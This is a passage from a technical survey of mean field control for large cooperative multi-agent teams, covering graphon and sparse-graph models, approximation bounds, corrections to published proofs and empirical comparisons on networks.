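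*Uniform-in-time convergence and turnpike properties of linear-quadratic mean field control problems* (Bayraktar and Jian, 2026) proves a general result of this type. In its continuous-time model, costs are quadratic and each agent's state changes linearly with its own state, its control and the team's average. Each agent is affected by its own noise and by noise common to all agents. The planner minimises the average cost up to a time T and may let each agent's control depend on everyone's noise. As the team grows, its optimal states and controls converge to those of the MFC problem, with an error bound whose constants do not depend on T.

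The linear-quadratic structure reduces each optimal control problem to a system of Riccati equations, whose solutions determine a feedback rule that is linear in the state and the population average. The analysis also requires stabilisability, meaning that some linear feedback makes deviations die out over time. Because the states are unbounded, the argument relies on this stability instead of the cap used for the discounted sum. Bayraktar and Jian also prove a turnpike property: over a long period, the optimal path of the MFC problem stays close to that of the corresponding long-run average problem, except near the beginning and the end. Their comparison of the finite team with the long-run problem therefore has one error term for the number of agents and another for the time near the two ends.

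In models with finitely many states, mixing can do the same work. Take two agents in different states who face the same population and follow the same policy, and let c be half the largest possible l1 distance between their next-state distributions. If c is below 1, their futures overlap and the difference between them partly disappears at each step. Repeating the Lipschitz calculation with c gives a growth factor of

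c + 2L_P + L_Π(1 + L_P)

in place of S. With L_P = L_Π = 0.1 this is c + 0.31, so errors stay bounded for all time whenever c is below 0.69. In the small two-state example, c is 0.35 if every agent tries to move with probability 1/2. Adding population effects of this strength, and assuming that they leave c at 0.35, gives a factor of 0.66. With the earlier sampling terms, the expected l1 distance is then at most 20.6/√N at every time, or 0.21 for 10,000 agents, whatever the discount factor.

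This covers policies that keep the agents moving. If every agent stays put under a policy, c is 1, because two agents in different states never reach the same state. A bound on the policy gap also has to cover the team's own best policy, which may be one where agents stay put.

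## Agents that interact through a dense graph

The approximation argument for identical agents does not cover a ride-hailing fleet with several types of vehicle, or a computer network in which each machine catches infections only from machines it exchanges data with. One way to extend the argument is to sort the agents into a few classes, each with its own rules. Another is to give every agent its own position in a network and describe the network by a function that is also defined for an infinite population.

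### Sorting agents into classes

Mondal, Agarwal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri divide N agents into K classes, where class k contains Nₖ identical agents that share a reward function, transition rule and policy. The infinite model follows one representative agent from each class. The bound on the evaluation gap depends on which distribution the agents respond to. Apart from constants and a factor of √|X| + √|U|, the bounds for a team of 10,000 are as follows.

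| Agents respond to | Bound proportional to | One class | Ten classes of 1,000 | Every agent its own class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint distribution of class and state | Σₖ √Nₖ / N | 0.01 | 0.032 | 1 |
| Distribution within each class | Σₖ 1/√Nₖ | 0.01 | 0.32 | 10,000 |
| Distribution of states in the whole team | A Σₖ √Nₖ / N + B/√N | 0.01A + 0.01B | 0.032A + 0.01B | A + 0.01B |

A small class carries little weight in the joint distribution. If agents respond to the distribution within each class, however, four agents can matter as much as four thousand. Suppose the traffic in a city depends on the fraction of its four ambulances that are on the road. This class adds 1/√4 = 0.5 to the sum Σₖ 1/√Nₖ, but only √4/10,000 = 0.0002 to the joint-distribution bound. The discount condition also becomes stricter as the number of classes grows. The bound on how much an error can grow in one step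 is now

1 + K·L_Π + K·L_P(2 + K·L_Π).

With L_P = L_Π = 0.1, this is 1.31 for one class and 5 for ten. With ten classes, γ would therefore have to be below 0.2, unless each class had less influence as the number of classes grew.

When agents respond only to the whole team's states, errors in different classes can cancel. If one class has too many infected computers and another has too few, the overall infected share may still be right. But the cancellation doesn't last if the two classes recover at different speeds, so the term with A remains.

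With the constants from the earlier numerical example, the joint-distribution bound for 10,000 agents is 5.4 with one class and 17.2 with ten. The gap cannot exceed 6.67, so the ten-class bound is uninformative until the team has about 67,000 agents.

If every agent is its own class, the bounds no longer shrink as the team grows. Mondal, Agarwal and their co-authors warn that MFC may be a poor approximation when a team is too heterogeneous. But the bounds are pessimistic in this case because they add up the errors class by class. Suppose each agent tosses a fair coin to choose between two states. The model gives each one-agent class a probability of 1/2 for each state, while the actual agent is in only one. The l1 distance between the joint distributions is therefore 1 for every N. Yet the share of the team in state 1 has a standard deviation of only 0.005 for 10,000 agents. A model that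 keeps agents distinct can do better if its error is measured only on such averages.

### Graphs as functions on a square

Suppose agent j affects agent i with a weight ξᵢⱼ between 0 and 1. Agent i responds to its neighbourhood measure,

μₜⁱ(x) = (1/N) Σⱼ ξᵢⱼ · 1{agent j is in state x at time t},

which is the weighted share of the team in state x. If all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary empirical distribution. Otherwise it adds up to less than 1, and poorly connected agents feel less of the population.

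To compare networks of different sizes, Hu and colleagues turn each one into a function on the unit square. Agent i receives the interval of labels from (i−1)/N to i/N. The step graphon W_N(α, β) is then the weight between the two agents whose intervals contain α and β. One can picture it as an N × N grid of shaded squares. A graphon W is the limit of such pictures as the grid becomes finer, and the cut norm measures how close they are to it:

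‖W_N − W‖□ = sup over S, T ⊂ [0, 1] of |∫_S ∫_T (W_N(α, β) − W(α, β)) dβ dα|.

The Erdős–Rényi graph, which links each pair of agents independently with probability p, shows why the norm takes this form. With p = 1/2, every entry of the grid is 0 or 1 and so differs by 1/2 from the constant graphon W = 1/2. The average absolute difference (the L1 distance) therefore stays at 1/2 however large the graph is. The cut norm compares only the total number of links between groups of agents. About half of the possible links between any two large groups exist, and the cut-norm distance to the constant graphon shrinks like 1/√N. In the limit, every agent responds to the same population distribution, scaled by 1/2, and the problem reduces to ordinary MFC.

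In a two-community network, the graphon is p when both labels lie in the same half of [0, 1] and q otherwise. If p = 0.8, q = 0.2, and 30% of the computers in the first community and 10% in the second are infected, a computer in the first community has an infected neighbourhood mass of 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.13, compared with 0.07 for one in the second. This network is also a two-class model. In their third example, Hu and colleagues place the labels on a circle and let the weight fall with the distance between them. Every agent then has its own neighbourhood, so the model is not equivalent to one with a finite number of classes.

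The agents must be labelled in an order that lets the step graphons converge. If the designer numbers the agents of the two communities alternately, the step graphons become ever finer checkerboards. These don't converge in cut norm to any graphon, because the odd-numbered agents are always more densely linked to each other than to the even-numbered ones. The theory also requires dense graphs, in which the number of links grows like N². If each agent has only ten neighbours as N grows, W_N converges to zero and the limit contains no interaction.

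### The graphon control problem

The infinite population has one agent for each label α in [0, 1]. An agent with label α has state distribution μₜ^α and follows a local policy π^α, which depends on its own state and does not change over time. The family of all these policies is the policy ensemble π. The agent responds to

μₜ^{α,W}(x) = ∫ W(α, β) μₜ^β(x) dβ,

and its state distribution evolves according to

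μₜ₊₁^α = Σₓ Σᵤ μₜ^α(x) π^α(u | x) P(x, μₜ^{α,W}, u).

The controller chooses π to maximise J(π), the expected discounted reward averaged over the labels. Hu and colleagues point out that treating the label as a part of the state that never changes turns this into an ordinary MFC problem. But the state space is then infinite, so a bound that grows with √|X| is no longer useful.

Their main theorem assumes that all agents start from the same state distribution, and that:

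- W_N converges to W in cut norm;
- W is Lipschitz in both labels, with constant L_W;
- the reward is bounded, and the reward and the transition rule are Lipschitz in the neighbourhood measure, with constants L_r and L_P;
- policies are Lipschitz in the label, so that π^α(· | x) and π^β(· | x) are at most L_Π|α − β| apart in l1 distance for every state x.

Unlike the earlier condition on policies, the last one concerns how similar neighbouring agents' policies are. These policies do not react to the population.

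Under these assumptions the value gap goes to zero, and it does so at the rate 1/√N if the graphs also converge at that rate. If an optimal ensemble exists and each agent i uses its policy π^{i/N}, then the team's policy is ε-Pareto optimal for every large enough team, meaning its average reward is within ε of the best possible. The theorem covers networks whose weights ξᵢⱼ equal W_N(i/N, j/N), and random networks in which agents i and j have a link of weight 1 with probability W_N(i/N, j/N) and otherwise no link.

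If the graphon W is Lipschitz with constant L_W, agents with nearby labels respond to nearly the same population, because μ^{α,W} and μ^{α′,W} differ by at most L_W|α − α′|. For example, if agents are placed on a circle and the weight falls linearly from 1 for agents at the same point to 0 for agents on opposite sides, then L_W = 2. Two agents whose labels are 0.01 apart then have neighbourhood measures that differ by at most 0.02. In a team of 10,000, an interval of length 0.01 contains a hundred agents, who form an approximate class even though no two of them are identical.

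The two-community graphon is not Lipschitz, because it jumps at 1/2. Hu and colleagues remark that piecewise Lipschitz continuity is enough, but they don't prove it. It is enough because a jump causes problems only for agents whose interval of labels straddles it, and with a fixed number of jumps these agents make up a share of order 1/N of the team. The policies must also be allowed to jump at the same labels, since otherwise agents on either side of the boundary would have to behave alike.

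### The proof

The proof first bounds the difference between the neighbourhood measure of agent i and that of a label in its interval. Part of this difference comes from sampling, because the actual states of the agents replace their distributions. The rest comes from the graph, because W_N replaces W. Convergence in cut norm controls the graph part, since it makes

∫ |∫ (W_N(α, β) − W(α, β)) g(β) dβ| dα

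small for all functions g with values between −1 and 1 at once. One can take g(β) to be the probability that an agent with label β is in a given state.

Hu and colleagues use an earlier theorem on graphon games to handle the sampling error with weighted links. Random links add an error of at most √(8 ln 2 · |X|/N), which follows from the same sub-Gaussian argument as for identical agents. The sampling error does not grow with the number of different labels, because each agent responds to an average over the whole team.

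The proof then uses induction over time to compare the distribution of agent i's state with that of a label in its interval. The difference at the next step has three parts: L_P times the neighbourhood error, the difference carried over from the present step, and a policy error of at most L_Π/N, because agent i uses the policy for i/N instead of the exact label's policy. The rewards differ for the same three reasons, and summing the discounted differences gives the theorem.

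### Where the theorem needs repair

The 1/√N rate in the conclusion depends on the rate assumed for the graphs. That assumption holds if the designer builds the network from a Lipschitz graphon with weights W(i/N, j/N), because W_N is then within 2L_W/N of W everywhere. A network the designer did not build may converge more slowly. For example, suppose the first of the two communities with p = 0.8 and q = 0.2 contains a share 1/2 + N^(−1/4) of the agents instead of half. Suppose also that there is only one state, so that nothing is random, and that each agent's penalty is the distance between its total neighbourhood weight and 0.5. The infinite model has two equal communities and no penalty. In the finite team, every agent's penalty is 0.6·N^(−1/4) per step, which is 0.06 for 10,000 agents and 0.019 for a million. The finite team still converges to the infinite model, but only at the graph's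 rate. A designer who knows the actual proportions can correct this by using them in the infinite model.

The theorem also has no condition on γ, although the constants in its induction grow with time. The proof shows an error of order 1/√N at each fixed time, then sums the errors as if one constant held for all times. That step can fail, as the earlier example with a growing imbalance shows. In that example every agent affects every other with weight 1, so the graph error is zero, and the reward and transitions are Lipschitz. Yet at γ = 0.95 the value gap shrinks much more slowly than 1/√N. The gap still converges to zero, by the capping argument from the previous section. The 1/√N rate holds if γ(1 + L_P) < 1, a condition Hu and colleagues impose in a later theorem. With L_P = 0.1, this allows γ up to about 0.91. At γ = 0.95 the capping argument still gives a rate of N^(−0.27), so halving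 the bound takes about thirteen times as many agents.

Random links raise another difficulty because the proof treats them as independent of the agents' current states. That independence holds at time 0, or if the network draws new links at every step, but the links in the model are permanent. If a computer with few possible contacts becomes infected, that is evidence that it has a link to an infected machine. Plain convergence holds here too, but proving it requires a different argument.

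The benchmark class raises a more serious problem. To bound the N agents' best reward from above, the proof turns their separate policies into a step ensemble, which assigns agent i's policy to every label in agent i's interval. But agents with adjacent intervals may have completely different policies, so this ensemble may violate the Lipschitz condition on labels.

As an example where this matters, let W(α, β) = (α + β)/2 and suppose again that there is only one state. An agent with label α has a total neighbourhood weight of α/2 + 1/4. Action 1 earns that weight minus 1/2, and action 0 earns nothing, so agents with labels above 1/2 should choose 1 and the others 0. A large finite team can do this and earn about 1/16 (0.0625) per step. With L_Π = 1, the probability of choosing 1 can rise by at most 1/2 across the whole range of labels, and the best such ensemble earns only 1/48 (about 0.021).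 The value gap stays near 0.042 per step however large the team is. With L_Π = 10 it would be about 0.0008. Plain convergence therefore fails if the infinite model optimizes only over ensembles with a fixed Lipschitz constant. Letting it use all measurable ensembles, including discontinuous ones, fixes this.

This repair makes it harder to apply the policy to a finite team. Suppose an ensemble assigns the best policy to every irrational label and the worst policy to every rational one. The rational labels have total length zero, so the infinite population earns the optimal reward. But agent i in a team of N has the label i/N, which is always rational, so every agent in every finite team receives the worst policy. Requiring some continuity in the label rules this out, because the policy at i/N must then resemble the policies at nearby labels.

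Without continuity, the designer can draw a label αᵢ at random from agent i's interval and give the agent the policy π^{αᵢ}. A coupling argument then shows that the team's expected reward is close to J(π). Next to each agent, run an imaginary copy with the same label, policy and random draws, but let the copy respond to μₜ^{αᵢ,W} instead of to the agent's real neighbours. The copies are independent of one another and of the links. Let pₜ be the average probability that an agent and its copy are in different states at time t. If one matches the random draws as closely as possible, then

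pₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 + L_P) pₜ + (L_P/2) · (√(|X|/N) + 2|X| · ‖W_N − W‖□).

In the factor 1 + L_P, the 1 accounts for existing differences and L_P for their effect on the neighbours. The remaining terms are the sampling error and the graph error. Since p₀ = 0 and γ(1 + L_P) < 1, the discounted errors add up to order 1/√N + ‖W_N − W‖□. For larger γ, the bound pₜ ≤ 1 still gives convergence, but at a slower rate.

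This argument does not require W or the policies to be continuous in the labels. It also covers permanent random links, because the copies' states do not depend on the links. In a step ensemble, every label in agent i's interval has the same policy, so the choice of αᵢ makes no difference and the bound applies to any N separate local policies. The optimal value of the N-agent problem therefore converges to the best value over measurable ensembles.

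### Solving the problem in blocks

An ensemble with a different policy for every label is too large to compute, so Hu and colleagues divide the labels into M blocks and treat all agents in a block as identical. The controller then tracks M state distributions and chooses M policies. With two states, two actions and ten blocks, the state of the decision process has ten numbers and the action has twenty, compared with one and two in ordinary MFC. Each real agent uses the policy of the block label nearest to its own.

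The paper's block theorem assumes γ(1 + L_P) < 1 in addition to the assumptions of the main theorem. Under these conditions, for every ε there are numbers M_ε and N_ε such that the optimal policy for M_ε blocks is ε-Pareto optimal for every team of at least N_ε agents. A companion theorem on the existence of an optimal block policy has the condition γ(1 + L_P) < ∞, which always holds, but its proof uses γ(1 + L_P) < 1.

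The error from using blocks builds up over time. Let A_t bound the average difference between the label distributions and their block versions after t steps. Hu and colleagues derive

A_{t+1} ≤ (1 + L_P) A_t + c/M, with c = L_Π + 2L_P L_W + L_W.

Starting from zero, this gives

A_t ≤ (c/M) · ((1 + L_P)ᵗ − 1)/L_P,

and the neighbourhood measures differ by at most a further 2L_W/M. The published bound omits the division by L_P. This doesn't change the order 1/M, but for L_P = 0.1 it makes the main term ten times too small. With L_P = 0.1, L_W = 2 and L_Π = 1, the corrected bound after ten steps is about 58/M. For ten blocks that is 5.8, well above the largest possible l1 distance of 2, and for a hundred blocks it is 0.58.

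The block proof has a problem similar to the one with step ensembles. It replaces the team's best policies with the policies at the block labels, so if odd-numbered agents always choose 0 and even-numbered agents always choose 1, each block keeps only one of the two choices. The theorem's conclusion still holds, but for a different reason. As M grows, ensembles that are constant on each block can approximate any measurable ensemble, so the best block value approaches the same limit as the N-agent value. This argument gives no rate in M, because approximating a rapidly alternating ensemble takes very many blocks.

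### Continuous-time results for agents that are not identical

*Probabilistic Analysis of Graphon Mean Field Control* (Cao and Laurière, 2025) studies a continuous-time model in which each agent has a state in d-dimensional space, moves under its own noise and incurs costs up to a fixed final time. Each agent's weights on the others sum to 1. With linear dynamics, convex costs and the same rules for all agents, the lowest average cost that N agents can achieve converges to the optimal cost of the graphon problem as N grows.

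The benchmark class in this result allows each agent's control to use the whole team's information. Cao and Laurière construct near-optimal controls in which each agent uses only its own starting state and its own past noise.

They also don't have to assume that neighbouring agents behave alike. They prove that the optimal states of two labels u and v differ in mean square by at most a constant times the difference between their starting states, also in mean square, plus

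∫ |G(u, w) − G(v, w)| dw,

where G is the graphon. Agents with similar starting points and similar connections therefore have similar optimal behaviour. The result holds for almost every label, and the construction picks a label from each agent's interval outside the exceptional set, which has length zero. This excludes the example with rational labels.

In return, the graph and starting distributions must satisfy stronger conditions. The total weight of each agent's links must be at least proportional to N, the graphon and the starting distributions must be continuous on each of finitely many blocks, and W_N must converge in L1. The last condition excludes networks with random 0–1 links, such as the Erdős–Rényi graph with p = 1/2, whose L1 distance from its graphon does not shrink as N grows. If the graph error is also of order 1/N and the graphon and starting distributions are Lipschitz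 on each block, Cao and Laurière obtain a rate, which is N^(−1/4) when d is below 4 and the states have few extreme values. At that rate, halving the bound takes sixteen times as many agents.

In *A non–exchangeable mean field control problem with controlled interactions*, Djete (2025) assumes only convergence in cut norm and does not require the graphon to be continuous. The planner controls both the agents' actions and how strongly they use their links, as when a social media platform influences whom its users follow. The N agents' controls may depend in any measurable way on the whole team's history. Djete proves that their optimal value converges to that of the infinite model, but the proof uses compactness and so gives no rate of convergence.

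To adapt a measurable control to a finite team, Djete approximates it by a Lipschitz control and samples that at the labels i/N. Because the Lipschitz control is continuous, its values at i/N are close to its values at nearby labels. He first lets the number of agents N go to infinity, and then refines the Lipschitz approximation. Taking the limits in this order would also let Hu and colleagues keep their fixed labels.

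In Djete's infinite model, the optimal value is also maximised over how starting states are matched to labels, but in a real network this matching is already fixed. For example, if half the agents in a two-community network start in state 1, the infinite model could place all of them in the same community. Comparing the finite and infinite optimal values is sound if all agents start in the same state, because there is then nothing to match. Otherwise, both problems should use the same matching.

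*Optimal Graphon Control of Collective Dynamics* (Miller and Su, 2026) treats the network itself as the control. Each agent holds an opinion and moves towards or away from the others according to a fixed response function, and a platform decides how much attention each agent pays to every other. Each agent's attention sums to 1, and the share that can go to any one sender is capped. The platform minimises disagreement over time, plus penalties for concentrated attention and for a final average opinion away from a target. The dynamics are deterministic, so there is no sampling error. Miller and Su prove that the optimal values for finite teams converge to the infinite model's optimal value as first the network and then the starting opinions are refined.

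Miller and Su also had to choose a class of controls that works for both finite and infinite populations. They limit the total variation of the controls, which is the total amount the attention pattern changes across the receivers' labels. This limit allows jumps, and replacing a function by its averages over N intervals never increases its total variation. A Lipschitz condition on the receivers' labels would fail because a finite network corresponds to a step function, which is not Lipschitz unless it is constant.

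A similar limit on policies would suit the problem of Hu and colleagues. If the policies in an ensemble change by at most R in total across all labels, the average policy error is at most R/N when sampling at i/N and at most R/M when using M blocks. In the example where agents with labels above 1/2 should choose 1, the best ensemble has a single jump of l1 size 2, so R = 2 is enough. But the limit narrows the benchmark class. If odd-numbered agents always choose 0 and even-numbered agents always choose 1, the total variation is 2(N − 1), which exceeds any fixed R once the team is large enough.

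## Unequal influence and sparse graphs

Graphon models take a lot of computation to solve and do not cover networks in which each agent has only a few neighbours. A designer might prefer to ignore the network, solve the ordinary MFC problem and give its policy to the team. Whether this works depends on how rewards and transitions vary with what each agent sees.

### Rewards that average out

Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2022), in *Can Mean Field Control (MFC) Approximate Cooperative Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL)*, describe influence by a matrix W, where W(i, j) is the weight of agent j in agent i's view of the team. That view is

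μₜⁱ(x) = Σⱼ W(i, j) · 1{agent j is in state x at time t},

and νₜⁱ is the same for actions. Each row of W sums to 1, so a view is a probability distribution. Each column must sum to 1 as well, which makes the matrix doubly stochastic. An agent may put all its weight on one neighbour or spread it over a thousand, but every agent has the same total influence. If everyone watched a single leader, the leader's column would sum to N and the theorem would not apply.

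The reward must be affine in the view:

r̃(x, μ, u, ν) = Σ a(x′)μ(x′) + Σ b(u′)ν(u′) + f(x, u).

The coefficients a and b are the same for every agent, whatever its state. Transitions and policies are Lipschitz as before, and γS_P < 1, with the same S_P as in the theorem on constrained problems. Under these assumptions, the theorem bounds the evaluation gap of ordinary MFC by a constant times (√|X| + √|U|)/√N. The constant does not depend on W, so the designer would not need to know the network.

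The reason is a change in the order of summation. The part of the average reward that comes from the agents' views of states is

(1/N) Σᵢ Σₓ a(x) μⁱ(x) = (1/N) Σⱼ a(xʲ) Σᵢ W(i, j) = (1/N) Σⱼ a(xʲ) = Σₓ a(x) μᴺ(x),

because each column sums to 1. Unequal views shift reward from one agent to another but leave the average alone.

Suppose 30 out of 100 computers are infected, and each computer receives a penalty of 0.2 times the infected share, weighted by its row of W. The average penalty is 0.06 under every doubly stochastic W. If only healthy computers are penalized, the average depends on W. It is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.042 under uniform influence, but zero if each computer is influenced only by itself, because the weighted infected share is then zero for every healthy computer. The affine form excludes this second penalty, which multiplies the weighted share by a function of the computer's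 own state.

### A counterexample with affine rewards

The summation takes the agents' states as given, but the network also affects how those states change. Let W be the identity matrix, which is doubly stochastic and lets each agent see only itself. There are two states, 0 and 1, and each agent's reward equals its state. An agent's next state is 1 with probability p², where p is the fraction of 1s it sees. Half the agents start in state 1, actions have no effect, and γ = 0.1.

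The theorem's assumptions all hold. The reward is affine, and the transition rule is Lipschitz with L_P = 2. If policies ignore the population, S_P = 1 + 2L_P = 5, so γS_P = 0.5.

Agents in state 1 see a fraction of 1, agents in state 0 see a fraction of 0, and all of them stay in their current state. Half the team therefore earns 1 at every step, and the average discounted reward is 0.5/0.9 = 0.556. In the ordinary MFC model, the fraction in state 1 is squared at each step, from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.0625, and the value is 0.526. The gap of 0.030 is the same for every even N. With a single action, the theorem's bound is 3.26/√N, which falls below 0.030 at about 12,000 agents, so the theorem as stated is false.

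The mistake is in an appendix lemma that compares the team's next distribution with the mean-field prediction. In the model, agent i's next state has the distribution P(xⁱ, uⁱ, μⁱ, νⁱ), where μⁱ and νⁱ are the agent's own view of the team. The lemma replaces them with the whole team's distributions, μᴺ and νᴺ. Several lemmas make the same substitution in the policy. The proof thus establishes a narrower theorem, in which W affects only the rewards, while transitions and policies depend on the whole team's distributions. In that version, the agents in the example would all see the fraction 0.5 at the start, and the team would follow the MFC prediction up to sampling error.

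The summation argument extends to some transitions that depend on the network. Suppose that at each step agent i copies a neighbour with a fixed probability, choosing neighbour j with probability W(i, j), and otherwise follows a rule that depends only on its own state and action. If each agent's policy depends only on its own state, the team's expected next distribution does not depend on W. If rewards are also affine, the evaluation gap is exactly zero for every N.

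Epidemics do not have this form, because only a susceptible agent can catch an infection, so the effect of its neighbours depends on its own state. The example that Mondal and colleagues give, in which firms invest in product quality, also lacks this form. An investment raises quality less if neighbouring firms already have high quality, so the neighbours' average multiplies a term in the firm's own quality. The narrower theorem therefore does not cover this example, although the error in their simulations still falls as the number of firms grows.

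### When views resemble the whole team

Ordinary MFC can also work for nonlinear transitions if every agent's view is close to the team's distribution. Suppose W is symmetric and doubly stochastic, and let m be the fraction of agents in state 1. The root-mean-square difference between the agents' views and m is then at most

λ √(m(1 − m)),

where λ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of W, leaving out one eigenvalue of 1 that every such matrix has. The difference 1 − λ is the spectral gap. With uniform influence λ is 0, and for the identity matrix it is 1.

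*Mean-field Approximations for Stochastic Population Processes with Heterogeneous Interactions* (Sridhar and Kar, 2021) proves a result of this type for agents who update their states at random times under fixed rules. A mean-field model that wrongly assumes uniform influence is still accurate if W has a large spectral gap. A second model, which keeps the network by using separate equations for each agent, is accurate if the Frobenius norm of W (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is small. The norm is small when agents spread their weight over many others.

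Having many neighbours does not guarantee a large spectral gap. Suppose the team is split into two halves and each agent gives equal weight to everyone in its own half. If one half starts in state 1 and the other in state 0, the squaring rule keeps every agent in its starting state, as with the identity matrix, even though each agent sees N/2 others. If the designer instead assigns the starting states at random, the fraction of agents in state 1 starts near 0.5 in both halves, and the MFC prediction is good. Sridhar and Kar likewise find in simulations that the simple model may do well from random starting states but can be badly wrong from structured ones, where the model with separate equations stays accurate.

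For control, the spectral bound is more useful than assuming a random start because it holds for every arrangement of states, including those a policy is designed to produce. Sridhar and Kar, however, do not optimise over policies.

In continuous time, *Approximately optimal distributed stochastic controls beyond the mean field setting* (2023) studies a cooperative problem with a symmetric, doubly stochastic matrix. When each agent must act only on its own information, the N-agent problem coincides with the mean-field problem. The main example is a regular graph, in which all agents have the same number of neighbours. But if that number stays bounded as the team grows, the paper's authors do not expect the usual mean-field approximation to hold. *Approximately optimal distributed controls for high-dimensional stochastic systems with pairwise interaction* (2025) studies agents who interact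 through their controls.

### Why five neighbours are too few

Suppose each agent sees five neighbours with equal weight, and a fair coin toss sets each agent's initial state to 0 or 1. The fraction of 1s that an agent sees has standard deviation √(0.25/5), or about 0.22. In a team of a million, the overall fraction is within about 0.001 of one half. But the individual views are no more accurate than in a team of a hundred, and about 31,000 agents see no neighbour in state 1.

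These errors do not cancel when the agents respond nonlinearly. Under the squaring rule, with K neighbours, the expected fraction in state 1 after one step is

m² + m(1 − m)/K.

The second term is the variance of an agent's view. At m = 0.5, the fraction is 0.30 with five neighbours and 0.25 in the MFC model. The difference shrinks as K grows but does not depend on N.

Knowing the number of neighbours is enough for the first step but not for the second. After one step, two neighbours of the same agent have both responded to that agent's old state, so their states are correlated. The strength of the correlation depends on how the neighbours are connected to one another.

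| Large team, half in state 1 at the start | Expected fraction after one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MFC | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| Five neighbours, treated as independent at each step | 0.30 | 0.132 |
| Five neighbours, no short loops | 0.30 | 0.140 |
| Separate groups of six, each agent seeing the other five | 0.30 | 0.166 |

Agents in the last two rows have the same number of neighbours, follow the same rule and start the same way. The infinite model must therefore include the shape of the network around an agent as well as the distribution of states.

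### Local weak convergence

Local weak convergence provides a limit for sparse graphs that keeps this information. The k-hop neighbourhood of an agent consists of the agents within k links of it and the links among them. A sequence of graphs converges in the local weak sense if, for every fixed k, the distribution of the k-hop neighbourhood of a uniformly random agent, called the root, converges as N grows. Two neighbourhoods count as the same if they have the same shape, regardless of the agents' names.

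For example, a ring of N agents converges to an infinite line. A random graph in which everyone has five neighbours converges to an infinite tree in which everyone has five neighbours. The groups of six in the table converge to a single group of six.

The limit does not preserve the large-scale layout of the network. For example, a ring of 1,000 agents and ten separate rings of 100 have the same neighbourhoods up to 49 hops. This does not matter over a short horizon if agents respond only to their immediate neighbours, because influence then travels only one link per step. Two agents chosen at random from a large sparse graph are usually so far apart that, after a fixed number of steps, nothing has affected both of them. The team-wide average therefore becomes predictable in large graphs, even though what each agent sees remains random.

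However, the team may have to be very large before its neighbourhoods resemble those of the limit. In the tree with five branches, a five-hop neighbourhood contains 1,706 agents, so a team of 1,000 cannot contain one. A ten-hop neighbourhood contains about 1.7 million.

### Mean fields indexed by degree

*Learning Mean Field Control on Sparse Graphs* (Fabian, Cui and Koeppl, 2025) builds a control model on this limit, with a fixed number of steps T and finite sets of states and actions. All agents with the same number of neighbours, or degree, k share a policy, which may depend on the agent's own state and its neighbours' states. Each degree has its own mean field μₜᵏ, and the team's reward is a function of all these mean fields.

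If the graphs converge in the local weak sense, then for any fixed set of policies the empirical distribution within each degree converges to its mean field at every time. If the reward function is also continuous, the team's total reward converges too. Fabian and colleagues conclude that if one policy in a finite list is strictly best in the limit, it also has the highest expected reward on the list for every large enough team. In a single run, it earns the most only with a probability that tends to 1 as the team grows.

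The result gives no convergence rate, and the necessary team size depends on the margin Δ between the best candidate and the second best. The proof requires every candidate's evaluation gap to be below Δ/2. A finite list also leaves out almost all randomised policies, so the result does not bound the loss relative to the best possible policy.

The exact limit is too large to compute with. If an agent has ten neighbours, each in one of two states and with a degree between 1 and 10, there are about 20 million combinations of their states and degrees. Including agents more than one hop away adds many more. Fabian and colleagues therefore replace the limit with the two systems approximation, which simplifies it in three ways.

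- Agents whose degree is above a threshold k* share a single mean field and a single policy.
- A neighbour has degree k with probability proportional to k times the share of agents with that degree, since well-connected agents appear in more neighbourhoods.
- An agent of degree k ≤ k* draws the states of its k neighbours independently from one common distribution, and draws them afresh at every step.

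The last simplification discards the correlations between neighbours. For the squaring rule with five neighbours, it gives 0.132 in the table, compared with 0.140 for the graph without short loops and 0.166 for the separate groups. It accounts for most of the difference from ordinary MFC on the graph without short loops, but less of it on the separate groups.

Leaving out the well-connected agents would not work. In a power-law network, the share of agents with degree k is proportional to k raised to a negative power. With an exponent of −2.5, only about 4% of agents have more than five neighbours, but they account for about a third of the average degree.

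Fabian and colleagues tested the approximation on four problems and eight real networks, from a network of cities with about 14,000 nodes to a YouTube network with 3.2 million. They compared it with models based on Lp graphons and graphexes, which extend graphons to moderately sparse graphs but still require the average degree to grow without limit. In the SIS problem, agents can catch an infection, recover and catch it again, while in SIR they become immune once they recover. In the colouring problem, agents try to match a target distribution of colours without having neighbours of similar colours. In the rumour problem, agents gain by telling the rumour to those who have not heard it. The table gives the lowest and highest errors across the networks, where the error is half the l1 distance between the predicted and simulated state distributions, averaged over time.

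| Problem | Lp graphon | Graphex | Two systems approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | 10.1–28.2% | 3.8–10.9% | 1.6–5.0% |
| SIR | 4.9–10.0% | 1.0–4.6% | 0.6–2.6% |
| Colouring | 34.2–39.8% | 4.9–32.6% | 0.19–1.05% |
| Rumour | 9.7–22.6% | 2.7–9.0% | 1.7–5.0% |

The advantage is largest for colouring, where the chance that an agent ends up with a colour it did not choose grows with the square of the fraction of neighbours who share its colour. Small neighbourhoods matter most with this kind of nonlinearity. That chance also depends directly on the agent's degree, as do the infection probabilities in the other problems, so the tests favour a model that tracks degrees. A more detailed approximation that keeps some of the correlations lowered the SIS error on the YouTube network from 3.5% to 2.9%, but it was too slow for colouring and rumours.

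Besides testing predictions, Fabian and colleagues trained policies on artificial power-law graphs of 167 to 1,598 agents. One of their algorithms learns from the approximate limit, and another learns on the actual graph. Both produce policies that depend on an agent's own state and degree class, but not on its neighbours. The algorithm that learns on the graph beat IPPO, a standard method in which agents learn independently, in all sixteen combinations of problem and graph. For SIS with 1,598 agents, its total reward was −11.1, compared with −22.4 for IPPO.

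The scores for the algorithm that learns from the limit are harder to interpret, because Fabian and colleagues evaluated its policies in the approximate model rather than on the graph. In the rumour problem with 1,598 agents, it scored 1.33, while the algorithm trained on the graph scored 0.17. The difference could come from a better policy or from the model overestimating the score. Comparing the algorithm with IPPO does not measure the policy gap either, since IPPO may be far from the best that the team could do.

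### Neighbourhood distributions as the state

In *Mean-Field Control on Sparse Graphs*, Schmidt and Cui (2026) call the 2025 method heuristic and work with the exact limit. The state of their infinite model is a probability distribution over decorated rooted graphs, neighbourhoods with a marked root and a state attached to every agent. All agents share a policy that maps the root's neighbourhood to action probabilities. Once the controller chooses the policy, the distribution of neighbourhoods evolves deterministically, as the mean field does in ordinary MFC. The optimal value satisfies a Bellman equation.

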